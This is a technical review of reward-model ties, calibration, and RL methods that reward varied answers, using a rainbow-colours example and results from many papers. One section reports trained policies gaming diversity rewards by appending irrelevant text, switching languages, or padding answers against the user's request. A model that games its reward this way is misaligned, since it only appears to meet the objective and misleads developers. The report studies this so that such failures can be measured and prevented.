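Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO shrank all the reward gaps together, so ties were no easier to distinguish from clear pairs. With the tie-aware models, the gaps on ties became small relative to those on clear pairs. Under Rao and Kupper's rule for calling a tie, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs recognized 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs, while the tie-aware version recognized 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs. The tie-aware models also maintained translation quality, whereas adding the same ties to ordinary DPO lowered it. An automatic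 metric was used to label the ties, but this is still good evidence that a model can learn to recognize ties it hasn't seen.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure variety. Their tie-aware policies stayed closer to the reference model, which should help, but a spread of 1.3 isn't small when β is 0.1. A gap of that size means that training changed the odds between two tied translations by a factor of e¹³, or about 440,000. At β = 1, the spread was 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of only 5.5. (These are odds between exact texts, so a policy can shift them a lot without changing which meanings it expresses.)

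A model can also recognize a tie without scoring the answers equally. In Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 3, a tie is the most likely verdict whenever the two scores differ by less than 0.85. But RLHF uses only the score gap, and at β = 0.05 a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by more than 20 million.

Other experiments with language models did not test whether the models recognize ties or give varied answers. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which up to 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both answers the same quality score. In one such pair, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet and both scored 8.5, but the standard version of the dataset labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. On MT Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral's score rose from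 5.85 to 5.96 with the tie-aware method when a fifth of the training pairs were ties, but fell from 5.94 to 5.55 with ordinary DPO. Their accuracy test contained only pairs with a winner. Their claim that the method captures more diverse information refers to what the model learns from the training pairs, not to the variety of its answers.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* had Llama and Qwen label the ties, then compared the answers of a tie-aware policy with those of an ordinary DPO policy. The tie-aware policy won more often as the share of ties in the training data rose, and its lead was clearest when every pair was a tie. Ordinary DPO is a weak baseline in that case, because it can learn only arbitrary preferences from tied pairs.

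Tie labels are safest when both answers are correct, because wrong answers can differ in how wrong they are, as "pink" and "a spoon" do when the question asks for a color of the rainbow. *Reward Lightning* reports that a plain Bradley-Terry model often gave tied videos sizable score gaps and that tie-aware training clustered those gaps near zero. But in *SoliReward* (2025), counting two bad videos as tied lowered both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of videos from a policy trained with it. Two bad videos can both have deformed figures, but the figures in one may be more deformed than those in the other.

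*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Rao and Kupper's model directly in reinforcement learning. The policy writes several arguments, which are compared in a tournament that allows ties. Each argument's reward is its estimated strength minus a length penalty. A prior that favors moderate strengths keeps an undefeated argument's reward finite. The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the small gaps between nearly tied arguments.

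### Softening the labels

A simpler option keeps the Bradley-Terry model but changes each pair's label from a winner to z, the share of people who would prefer the first answer. Training then fits the score gap to that share.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual binary label with z, the target probability that the first response is preferred. A tie gets a z of 0.5, and a first response that is "slightly better" gets 0.75. The reward gaps between the two responses that best fit these labels are 0 and about 1.1. A z of 1 still has no finite best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

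Their method assumes that the labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer an answer, 60% of the labels could be "better" and 40% "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. They prove that if the labels are right on average, finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit noise. In their experiments, finer labels improved accuracy, and so did replacing some clear pairs with ties.

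The assumption fails if annotators favor familiar text. Soft labels then reflect this preference, and the reward model learns it. So soft labels can reduce errors from too few votes, but not a bias that the annotators share.

Some developers get nearly the same loss without labeling ties 0.5. *EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images, turns each suitable tie into two training pairs with opposite winners. If both copies train the same overall score, their losses add up to twice the loss for a label of 0.5. Including ties may not help, however. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simple game environments change, compared labeling ties 0.5 with leaving them out and found small, inconsistent differences.

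*ResponseRank* uses agreement among annotators without turning it into a probability. It ranks comparisons by agreement, so a pair on which all four annotators agreed should get a wider reward gap than a pair that split them. On RewardBench 2, this scored 3 points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Ranking pairs by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance and is a bad sign for methods that rely on "slightly better" labels. *ResponseRank* discards tied pairs. The paper reports policy training only for simulated robots and driving, so the method's effect on the variety of a language model's answers is unknown.

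### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores for each answer. If the distributions of two answers overlap heavily, a developer could treat the answers as tied and give both the average of their two scores.

Suppose each distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, centered on 4.2 for "blue", 3.9 for "indigo" and −0.6 for "pink". A random draw for "blue" beats one for "indigo" 76% of the time, while "indigo" almost always beats "pink". A rule that calls a tie whenever neither answer wins more than 90% of draws would treat the two correct colors as tied, but not either of them with "pink".

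The rule has two weaknesses. First, two answers can each tie with a third without tying with each other. With the same standard deviation and centers at 4.2, 3.8 and 3.4, the middle answer ties with both of the others, but the top one beats the bottom one 97% of the time. Second, the score distributions can overlap because the model is uncertain, even when the answers aren't equally good. If the standard deviation were 5, "indigo" would beat "pink" only 74% of the time, and a right answer and a wrong one would count as tied under the rule.

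*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* comes close to this idea by treating pairs as probable ties when the average gap across ten reward models is near zero. In one pair, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running they like and the other asks what kind of program they want. The average gap was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and calling this a tie seems right. In another pair, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one response lists themes while the other drifts into general remarks about poverty. The average gap was again zero, but the standard deviation was 0.36, so the models' disagreements may have canceled out.

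Earlier tests of distributional rewards, such as those in *Diverging Preferences*, checked whether the rewards could detect divided opinion. Detecting it is a different skill from recognizing that seven colors are equally correct answers. The tests also didn't measure how varied a policy's responses were.

### Rating answers one at a time

Regression trains a reward model to predict how good each answer is, rather than which of two answers is better, as in pairwise training. Annotators rate answers on a fixed scale, and the model learns to predict the ratings with as little squared error as possible. If "blue" and "indigo" both get a 4, they have the same target, even if nobody compares them.

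*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated both responses and then chose the one they preferred. The team trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested them on the original RewardBench. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5. A Bradley-Terry version that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7, and starting that version from the regression model raised its score to 93.7. Regression therefore loses little or no accuracy, but the original RewardBench has no tied answers, so these scores don't measure how well either method handles ties.

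Wang and colleagues also found that when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They conclude that comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss, which is probably true, but their method would also find consistent preferences if annotators chose at random. Annotators couldn't call a tie, and the team kept only the three most similar of three to five judgments. If every annotator picked one response as "slightly better" at random, those three would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 63% with four, and 100% with five. The 45.5% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often equally rated responses really differ.

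RewardBench 2 allows a rough comparison, on real ties, between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on pairs. Malik and colleagues report a Ties score of 76.5 for URM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ratings, and 72.9 for the Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, which was trained on pairs. With 102 prompts, that difference could easily be luck, and the two models had different training data. The rubric-based LMUnit judges scored about 90, and explicit rubrics greatly improved one judge in *Auto-Rubric*. Rubrics therefore have the best published results on tied answers, though these tests didn't measure how varied a policy's answers are after it is trained on rubrics.

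Developers of absolute scorers often regard ties as a defect. The scorer in *IRPM* (2026) gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. *IRPM* treats these ties as room to improve discrimination, and reduces them to 0.47% by averaging eight scores per response. This makes sense on benchmarks where every pair has a winner, but when two answers are equally good, averaging can turn a tie into a small, arbitrary difference in score. Suppose a judge rates two equally good jokes, and gives each an 8 half the time, a 7 a quarter of the time, and a 9 a quarter of the time. Single ratings tie 38% of the time, but averages of eight ratings tie only 14% of the time.

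A correctness check avoids this problem because a program that accepts all seven colors gives each the same reward. In the ModeBench experiments, however, the policy's variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons even though every correct solution earned the same reward. A correctness check also can't distinguish a good coffee joke from a bad one.

### Capping the score

A cap replaces any score above a "good enough" level with that level. It can fix even the faulty rainbow scores from the start of the report, where "blue" had 5.6, "indigo" 1.9 and "pink", a wrong answer, 1.2. Without a cap, no choice of β could both preserve variety and suppress wrong answers with those scores. With a cap of 1.9, all seven correct colors score 1.9 and "pink" stays 0.7 behind, which at β = 0.05 divides its odds by about 1.2 million.

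For these scores, any cap above 1.2 and up to 1.9 works. A cap of 3 would give "indigo" and "violet" lower rewards than the other colors, and a cap of 1 would reward "pink" as much as "blue". A reward model that passes the accuracy test in the Ties subset has a usable range like this for every prompt, however unequal its scores for correct answers are. This arithmetic doesn't show how varied a trained policy's answers would be.

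For jokes and essays, a cap discards differences that matter. If a passable joke and an excellent one earn the same reward, training doesn't push the policy toward the excellent one. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, helpfulness ratings differed by one point in 58% of the pairs where annotators slightly preferred one response, and by three or four points in 93% of the pairs where they strongly preferred one. A cap that merged the top two ratings would therefore mostly erase slight preferences. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of those preferences reflected real differences in quality.

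### Calibration within and across prompts

A single cap for all prompts also requires scores to be comparable across prompts. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The usable range might be 1.2 to 1.9 for a prompt about colors and 7.2 to 7.9 for one about months.

A reward model is calibrated within a prompt if the gaps between its scores match real differences in quality. It is calibrated across prompts if a 4 on one prompt means the same as a 4 on another. Best-of-N selection and RLHF need only calibration within a prompt. Caps and filtering a large dataset for its best responses also need calibration across prompts.

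Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measure how well reward models filter responses. They pool the responses to many prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and check how people rated them. On HelpSteer, where ratings run from 0 to 4, six reward models selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73.

They then subtracted from each score the average score of other generated responses to the same prompt. This leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw scores evidently contained some information about which prompts had received good responses, even though three of the six models were trained pairwise, which doesn't require models to learn this.

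They also showed that a model can do better on one kind of calibration and worse on the other. They trained small Qwen3 models on groups of four rated responses, with or without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the term ranked pairs within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who wants to use a cap might therefore have to accept slightly worse rankings.

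*Poolwise* didn't test ties or variety. Its accuracy measure counts only pairs with different ratings, so it can't show whether a reward model scores equally rated responses alike. But for 57 of the HelpSteer prompts, all four responses had the same rating, and the spread of the reward model's scores for them would be easy to compute.

### Subtracting the bias

If a reward model gives answers α points for every nat of log-probability, a developer could estimate α and take those points away:

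corrected score = r(x, y) − α̂ · log π_ref(y | x)

With RLHF, the policy's distribution over equally good answers becomes the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + (α − α̂) / β, where α̂ is the estimate of α. A perfect estimate makes the power 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratios between the probabilities of those answers.

The estimate would have to be very precise. The HelpSteer figure of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than a β of 0.05. Suppose the reference model outputs "blue" 20 times as often as "indigo". If α̂ is one standard error too low, the power is 2.4, and the policy outputs "blue" about 1,300 times as often as "indigo". If α̂ is one standard error too high, the power is −0.4, and the policy outputs "indigo" about three times as often as "blue". For long responses, a developer would also have to use a much smaller α̂, because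 0.57 is a per-token estimate.

The correction could also reward nonsense. The bias may hold among ordinary answers but level off for very improbable text. Subtracting it everywhere would then give 9.7 unearned points to a meaningless string that is 17 nats less probable than "blue". Applying the correction only to answers that pass a correctness check would avoid this, at least for closed lists.

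Corrections for length and style biases can easily overshoot. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests several on a reward model called FsfairX. Subtracting 0.001 points per character raised its accuracy from 78% to 85% when the better response was shorter and lowered it from 95% to 93% when the better response was longer, which is a reasonable tradeoff. Another method estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. This raised accuracy from 50% to 80% when the worse response had the fancier style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when the better response did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction largely replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

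Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons in the reward model that track length, bold text and similar features, and fixes their activations at typical values. It mostly avoided this trade-off, but partly because it changed little. For FsfairX, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points when the better response was shorter. Policies trained on preferences from the corrected model did somewhat better on tests of helpfulness. The experiments didn't cover typicality, tied answers or the variety of the policies' answers.

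## Can training reward a range of answers instead of one?

Equal scores leave the reference model's bias toward "blue" in place. To remove it, developers have to change the training objective. Some methods aim for a different distribution of answers. Others ask the policy for several answers at once and reward the whole set, or give each answer a bonus for differing from the policy's other answers.

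### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It starts from the policy that RLHF aims for, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The developer picks a threshold τ, and every answer that scores at least τ counts as good. The good answer that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Another good answer y will be exactly as likely as the anchor if its new reward R satisfies

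π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · e^(r(z)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for R gives

R(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old scores. In the faulty column of rainbow scores, "blue" scored 5.6, "indigo" 1.9 and "pink", a wrong answer, 1.2. Suppose the reference model says "blue" 40% of the time and "indigo" 2%. If the threshold is 1.5 and β is 0.05, "blue" is the anchor, and the new reward for "indigo" is 5.6 + 0.05 × ln 20, or 5.75. The other correct colors get similar adjustments, so the target policy names all seven equally often. It almost never says "pink", which stays 4.4 points behind "blue".

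MARA uses the old score of 1.9 for "indigo" only to check that the answer passes the threshold. It therefore works like a cap on the score, plus a correction for the reference model. The threshold needs to be in the same narrow range, above the score for "pink" and no higher than the score for "indigo".

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task where Qwen2.5-3B has to output either 1 or 2, on which ordinary training nearly always collapsed. With MARA, many runs ended near an even split, and the answers were correct as often as with ordinary training. This is the cleanest result for any method of this kind, because a program could check exactly which answers were correct.

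The results on creative questions are weaker. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot prompts with a Skywork reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm.

| Training | Distinct answers | Embedding distance | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
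| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version clearly produced more distinct answers than RLOO. Neither version improved embedding distance. Ordinary training had removed very few distinct answers in this experiment, so MARA had little to restore.

In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but the number of structurally distinct groups among those molecules was about the same.

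MARA equalizes probability across exact texts rather than across answers. If two long responses differ by 60 nats in log-probability, the less probable one gets 3 extra points at β = 0.05, even if it makes the same joke in odder words. A joke with many acceptable phrasings would also come up more often than a joke with few.

Sinha and colleagues propose a related correction that divides an outcome's reward by its probability. This is meant to cancel the factor that lets the more common of two equally good answers become increasingly favored during training.

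### Matching people's preferences

Equal shares are the wrong target for a question of taste. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, a developer may want the policy to suggest tea 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues showed that the usual KL penalty prevents this, and they replace it with the policy's own entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are:

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r(y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy's odds between two answers then equal the judges' odds. In the earlier coffee-and-tea example, standard RLHF produced a policy that suggested coffee 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' method, preference matching, produces one that suggests coffee 30% of the time.

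The reference model was useful, though, because it kept nonsense improbable. Suppose each of the seven rainbow colors scores 10 points above every other token in a vocabulary of 128,000. Each wrong token would then be about 22,000 times less likely than a correct color, but the wrong tokens are so numerous that they would make up 45% of the policy's answers. Xiao and colleagues use a variant restricted to responses that resemble natural language, which should avoid this problem.

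Preference matching reduced the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. More than half of the divergence remained in both cases. These results are from 2024 and were obtained on small models.

The method also copies the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. With the faulty rainbow scores, the target policy answers "blue" 42% of the time and "indigo" 1%, though this is still much more varied than standard RLHF at a low β. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) has the same weakness. It adds a term to GRPO that penalizes the squared difference between the policy's observed distribution of answers and a target derived from the rewards.

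### Stating the distribution in advance

A developer who knows which answers are valid can specify how often each should appear. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model toward such a target. For each prompt, the method samples a group of responses, sorts them into categories and compares each category's share with its target. It then gives a bonus to responses in categories that are too rare and a penalty to those in categories that are too common.

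The size of the bonus depends on how the developer measures the distance between the two distributions. The table shows this for a group of 16 answers in which ten are "blue" and one is "indigo", with a target share of one-seventh for each color.

| Measure of distance | Formula | Blue | Indigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | target − share | −0.48 | +0.08 |
| Forward KL | target / share − 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
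| Reverse KL | log(target / share) | −1.48 | +0.83 |

Squared error, which an earlier method called GAPO also uses, caps the bonus for "indigo" at one-seventh, however rare that answer becomes. With either KL version, the bonus keeps growing as the share of "indigo" answers shrinks.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried this on prompts such as "Name one of the five oceans", which are very close to the rainbow problem. The prompts covered 64 topics with five correct answers each. Forward KL matched the target best in every comparison, and squared error was nearly always worst. Results were much better when the prompt listed the five options. At most 4% of answers then fell outside the valid set, compared with at least 9.8% without the list, and the shares were closer to the target. Training a policy to spread its answers evidently sometimes leads it to give wrong ones.

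They also trained models to solve math problems in a target mix of five human languages, and programming problems in a target mix of five programming languages. Training on correctness alone had pushed the policy toward Chinese on one math dataset, Spanish on the other, and Python on the programming problems. MaD-RL kept the mix close to the target, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower than with correctness alone. Some of that drop is unavoidable when the target moves answers away from the languages the model handles best.

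The method can fail when a category becomes rare. In some runs, a category that should have been common fell below 2% of responses. At 2%, a group of 16 samples contains no example of it 72% of the time, so there is usually nothing to give the bonus to. If all 16 samples fall in one category, they all get the same penalty, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average. Kulkarni and colleagues had to start with supervised training on all five languages because the original model wrote nearly everything in English or Python. MARA has a similar limit because it can only adjust the rewards of answers the policy samples.

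### Rewarding a list

A model that gives one answer at a time gets no credit for the answers it didn't give. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model reason once and then list K answers. The reward is the number of valid answers in the list, plus a separate reward for correct formatting, which requires the answers to be distinct.

With K = 3, the list "blue, red, pink" earns 2 points, while "blue, indigo, violet" and "blue, red, green" each earn 3. A model can therefore give blue, red and green every time and still earn full points. If an app then picked one of those three at random for each user, two users would get different colors 67% of the time, compared with 86% for an even spread over all seven. The model doesn't need to include "indigo" until K = 7. With K = 8, it must add a wrong answer, because the rainbow has only seven colors.

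A second version of the method has the model state its confidence in each answer, and subtracts the average squared error of those confidences from the reward. Suppose the model lists two correct answers, "blue" and "red", at 90% and a wrong one, "pink", at 20%. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so the reward is 2 − 0.02, or 1.98. If the model had given "pink" 90%, the reward would have been 1.72. The penalty teaches the model to give the wrong answer low confidence, though the answer stays in the list.

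Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, on trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed, and on short Python problems. The table compares the version without confidences to a model trained the ordinary way and sampled three times.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
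| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Trivia | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Trivia | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Python | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Python | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

(The paper's formula for the third column gives a fraction, but the Python results exceed 1, so the figures appear to be counts.)

The lists contained more correct answers and took about half the tokens or less, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. On diagnosis, the accuracy of the first answer listed fell by 8 points. On Python, accuracy rose by 20 points, but ordinary training was a weak baseline, since the untrained model scored 34% when asked for several programs.

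Asking for a list, as verbalized sampling does, gave part of the benefit without the set reward. When the team asked the ordinarily trained diagnosis model for three answers, the number correct rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Training on the set reward raised it to 0.79. The gap widened with more samples. Ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses per patient, while 30 separate answers from the ordinary model contained about four.

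Training was stable for lists of two to five answers, and longer lists contained more correct diagnoses. The model's stated confidences were accurate on diagnosis but poor on the trivia questions, where they tended to add up to 100% even though the right answer was usually missing from the list.

### A bonus for being different

The remaining methods sample a group of responses to one prompt and reward each for its quality and for how much it differs from the others. They don't need a list of valid answers.

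*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* calls its version DARLING. A trained classifier decides which responses are equivalent, using the same human labels as NoveltyBench. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is

quality score × diversity

The paper gives an example with four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If the reward model scored all four jokes at 6, the "bug" jokes would each receive a reward of 4 and the others 6.

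DARLING can help a correct answer even when the reward model scores it too low. It multiplies each answer's score by the fraction of the other answers in the group that differ from it. Suppose a group of eight has six "blue", one "indigo" and one "pink", and the reward model gives them the faulty scores of 5.6, 1.9 and 1.2. Each "blue" differs from two of the seven others, so its reward is 5.6 × 2/7, or 1.6. "Indigo" and "pink" differ from all seven, so each keeps its full score. "Indigo" now has the highest reward, and training makes it more likely.

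But in a group with seven "blue" and one "pink", each "blue" gets a reward of 0.8 and "pink" still gets 1.2, so training rewards the wrong answer for being unusual. The danger is greatest on prompts with one right answer, where developers should want the answers to agree. A correctness check removes this danger by giving a wrong answer zero reward, however unusual it is.

Multiplication also requires positive scores. If the reward model had scored all four jokes at −6 instead of 6, the "bug" jokes would get −4 and the others −6, and training would favor the repeated joke. Developers therefore have to choose the scores' zero point carefully. Rescaling the two parts and adding them avoids this problem. In the paper's tests, the additive version produced nearly as many distinct answers in ten samples as multiplication did (5.23, compared with 5.49).

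In its main results, DARLING improved both diversity and quality over ordinary GRPO. On Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, GRPO lowered the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares responses, DARLING's win rate was 80%, compared with 73% for GRPO. On competition math, with a correctness check as the quality score, two Qwen3 models trained with DARLING had solve rates 2 to 4 percentage points higher than with GRPO on a single try, and 8 to 10 points higher when given 128 tries.

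DARLING's gains on NoveltyBench may be somewhat inflated, since it trained against a classifier built from the same labels as the one the benchmark uses to count distinct answers. The math results don't have that problem, because solving more problems in 128 tries requires attempts that differ in a useful way.

### Measuring difference as volume

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measure the variety of a whole group of responses. They treat each response's embedding as a vector of length one and record the similarity between every pair in a table. They base the diversity bonus on the determinant of that table, which is the squared volume the vectors span.

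For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two near-copies with similarity 0.9 give 0.19, and two very different responses with similarity 0.2 give 0.96. If any two responses in a larger group are identical, the determinant is zero, no matter how different the rest are. The training version adds a constant to the table's diagonal so that one repeat doesn't make the bonus infinitely negative.

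The team compared this with the more obvious choice, average distance between pairs. They trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each model 100 times. The last column is the chance that two samples name different cities.

| Training | Cities recommended | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 0.06 |
| Bonus for average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 0.62 |
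| Bonus for volume | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 0.71 |

Average distance can be high when a policy alternates between two very different answers, which is roughly what happened under the distance bonus. The volume bonus spread the answers over 11 cities, though nearly half were still Budapest. Both bonuses also replaced the original favorite, Tokyo, instead of adding alternatives to it. Tokyo got 97 of the 100 recommendations under GRPO, one under the volume bonus and none under the distance bonus.

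On grade-school math, the volume bonus left single-try accuracy about the same (76.3%, against 76.8% for GRPO) and raised the share of problems solved at least once in ten tries from 87.9% to 91.2%. It barely increased training time. The weight on diversity needs some care, since doubling it while also cutting the constant on the diagonal to a tenth lowered single-try accuracy to 63.5%.

### How models game the bonus

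A diversity bonus rewards responses that score as different on its measure, even if a user wouldn't consider them different. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found a clear case when they used a simple correctness check on math problems. The model learned to answer correctly, which earned the quality reward, and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse.

A diversity reward based on counting phrases is also easy to exploit. DARLING's developers tried replacing their classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. On math problems, the model started writing in other languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5% of problems on a single try, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with its classifier. The failure was easier to miss on chat prompts, where judges liked the responses about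 as much as DARLING's, but the model produced fewer distinct answers (3.6 versus 5.5).

Rewarding improbable text has a similar weakness. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues tested an earlier method that does this. On grade-school math, it produced twice as many distinct phrases as their own method but solved fewer problems within ten tries than plain GRPO (80% versus 88%).

An equivalence classifier is harder to fool, but DARLING's published examples suggest it can still be fooled. One prompt asks for a single store that sells leather wallets and says the user doesn't need to hear the thought process. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time adding several sentences of reasons despite the user's request. The paper counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ,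 but someone who wanted the name of a store would probably consider them the same answer.

Set-level rewards can have the same problem of deciding what counts as a different answer. Puri and colleagues treat two programs as different if their syntax differs. To show the variety their method produces, they print three programs for checking whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, so only the second takes a different approach.

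Another reply is to make the bonus conditional on quality and penalize known ways of gaming it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does both with a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, with an instruction as simple as "You are role 3". Each response earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and mentioning the role.

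The trained model gave 40 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, compared with 18 before training. On the paper's diversity tests, its average embedding distance was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best rival method. Its accuracy on seven general tests was about 10 points higher than the starting model's. These results are for the gate, roles and penalties used together. The training rewarded something close to embedding distance, so the count of shades is stronger evidence.

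A practical advantage of the roles is that a developer can leave them out on prompts with one right answer and get the model's standard behavior, or assign them at random when variety is useful.

### Who decides which answers are good?

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues stopped the irrelevant text by replacing the correctness check with a reward model, even for math. A reward model scores the whole response, so it can penalize a correct solution followed by irrelevant text. But this reintroduces the component that scored equally good answers unequally. MARA, MoDA and, on chat prompts, DARLING also rely on reward models.

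For creative questions, GX-Chen and colleagues set MARA's threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. Suppose a policy named all seven colors equally often and the threshold kept the top quarter of the faulty scores. Only "blue" and "red" would pass, so MARA would balance those two while training removed the other five.

MoDA's gate adapts to each prompt. It scores five answers from the model as it was before training and sets the threshold at

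lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

where α is a setting chosen by the developer (unrelated to the α for typicality bias). This works well or badly depending on whether the original model makes mistakes. The example uses the near-ideal rainbow scores, where all the correct colors are between 3.9 and 4.2, with α at 0.5.

| Five answers from the original model | Threshold | Correct colors that pass |
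|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue, red, green, pink | −0.10 | All seven |
| Blue, blue, blue, red, green | 4.12 | Blue |

In the first row, the wrong answer lowers the threshold to a sensible level. In the second row, every answer was correct, so a 0.1 difference counts as a failure of quality. Even with α at zero, the threshold would be 4.1, and "orange", "yellow", "indigo" and "violet" would all fail.

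The quality part of MoDA's reward magnifies the same small gaps because it divides a response's distance from the threshold by a multiple of the spread among the original scores. If that multiple is 1, "indigo" gets almost the full penalty in the second case for scoring 0.3 below "blue". GRPO's division by the standard deviation works in much the same way, and MoDA applies that too. The 40 shades of blue show that the gate can let many answers through in practice, but not which valid answers it kept out.

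A gate like this excludes atypical answers before the diversity bonus can help them. If reward models do have a typicality bias, the policy would spread its answers evenly over only the familiar correct ones. The number of distinct answers would still rise, so the training would look successful. None of these papers compares the answers that passed a gate with a full list of correct ones, though this would be easy for prompts like the rainbow one.

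*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the responding model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short, prompt-specific text that is added to the user's request. The second model's reward is higher when the responses are good, differ from one another, and differ from those the responding model would have given without the added text. Of 64 responses to a NoveltyBench prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the responding model directly, one of them DARLING. With four commercial models not used in its training, the second model multiplied the number of distinct responses by 4.5 to 10.

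Rewarding novelty suits brainstorming better than it suits prompts with many equally correct answers. By the paper's definition, "blue" isn't a creative answer to the rainbow prompt, because the model would have produced it anyway. The reward therefore replaces a bias toward "blue" with a bias against it, and the method still relies on a reward model to determine which unusual answers are good.

### What each method has to know

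The methods differ most in the information they need, and that largely decides where a developer can use them.

| Method | How it knows an answer is good | How it knows two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | A threshold on the score | It compares exact texts |
| Preference matching | Accurate gaps between scores | It compares exact texts |
| MaD-RL | A correctness check, if any | A fixed list of categories, with a share for each |
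| Multi-answer training | The valid set, or a program that checks answers | Exact matching, or differences in syntax |
| DARLING | A positive quality score | A trained classifier |
| Volume bonus | A reward model's score | Embeddings |
| MoDA | A threshold set for each prompt | Embeddings |

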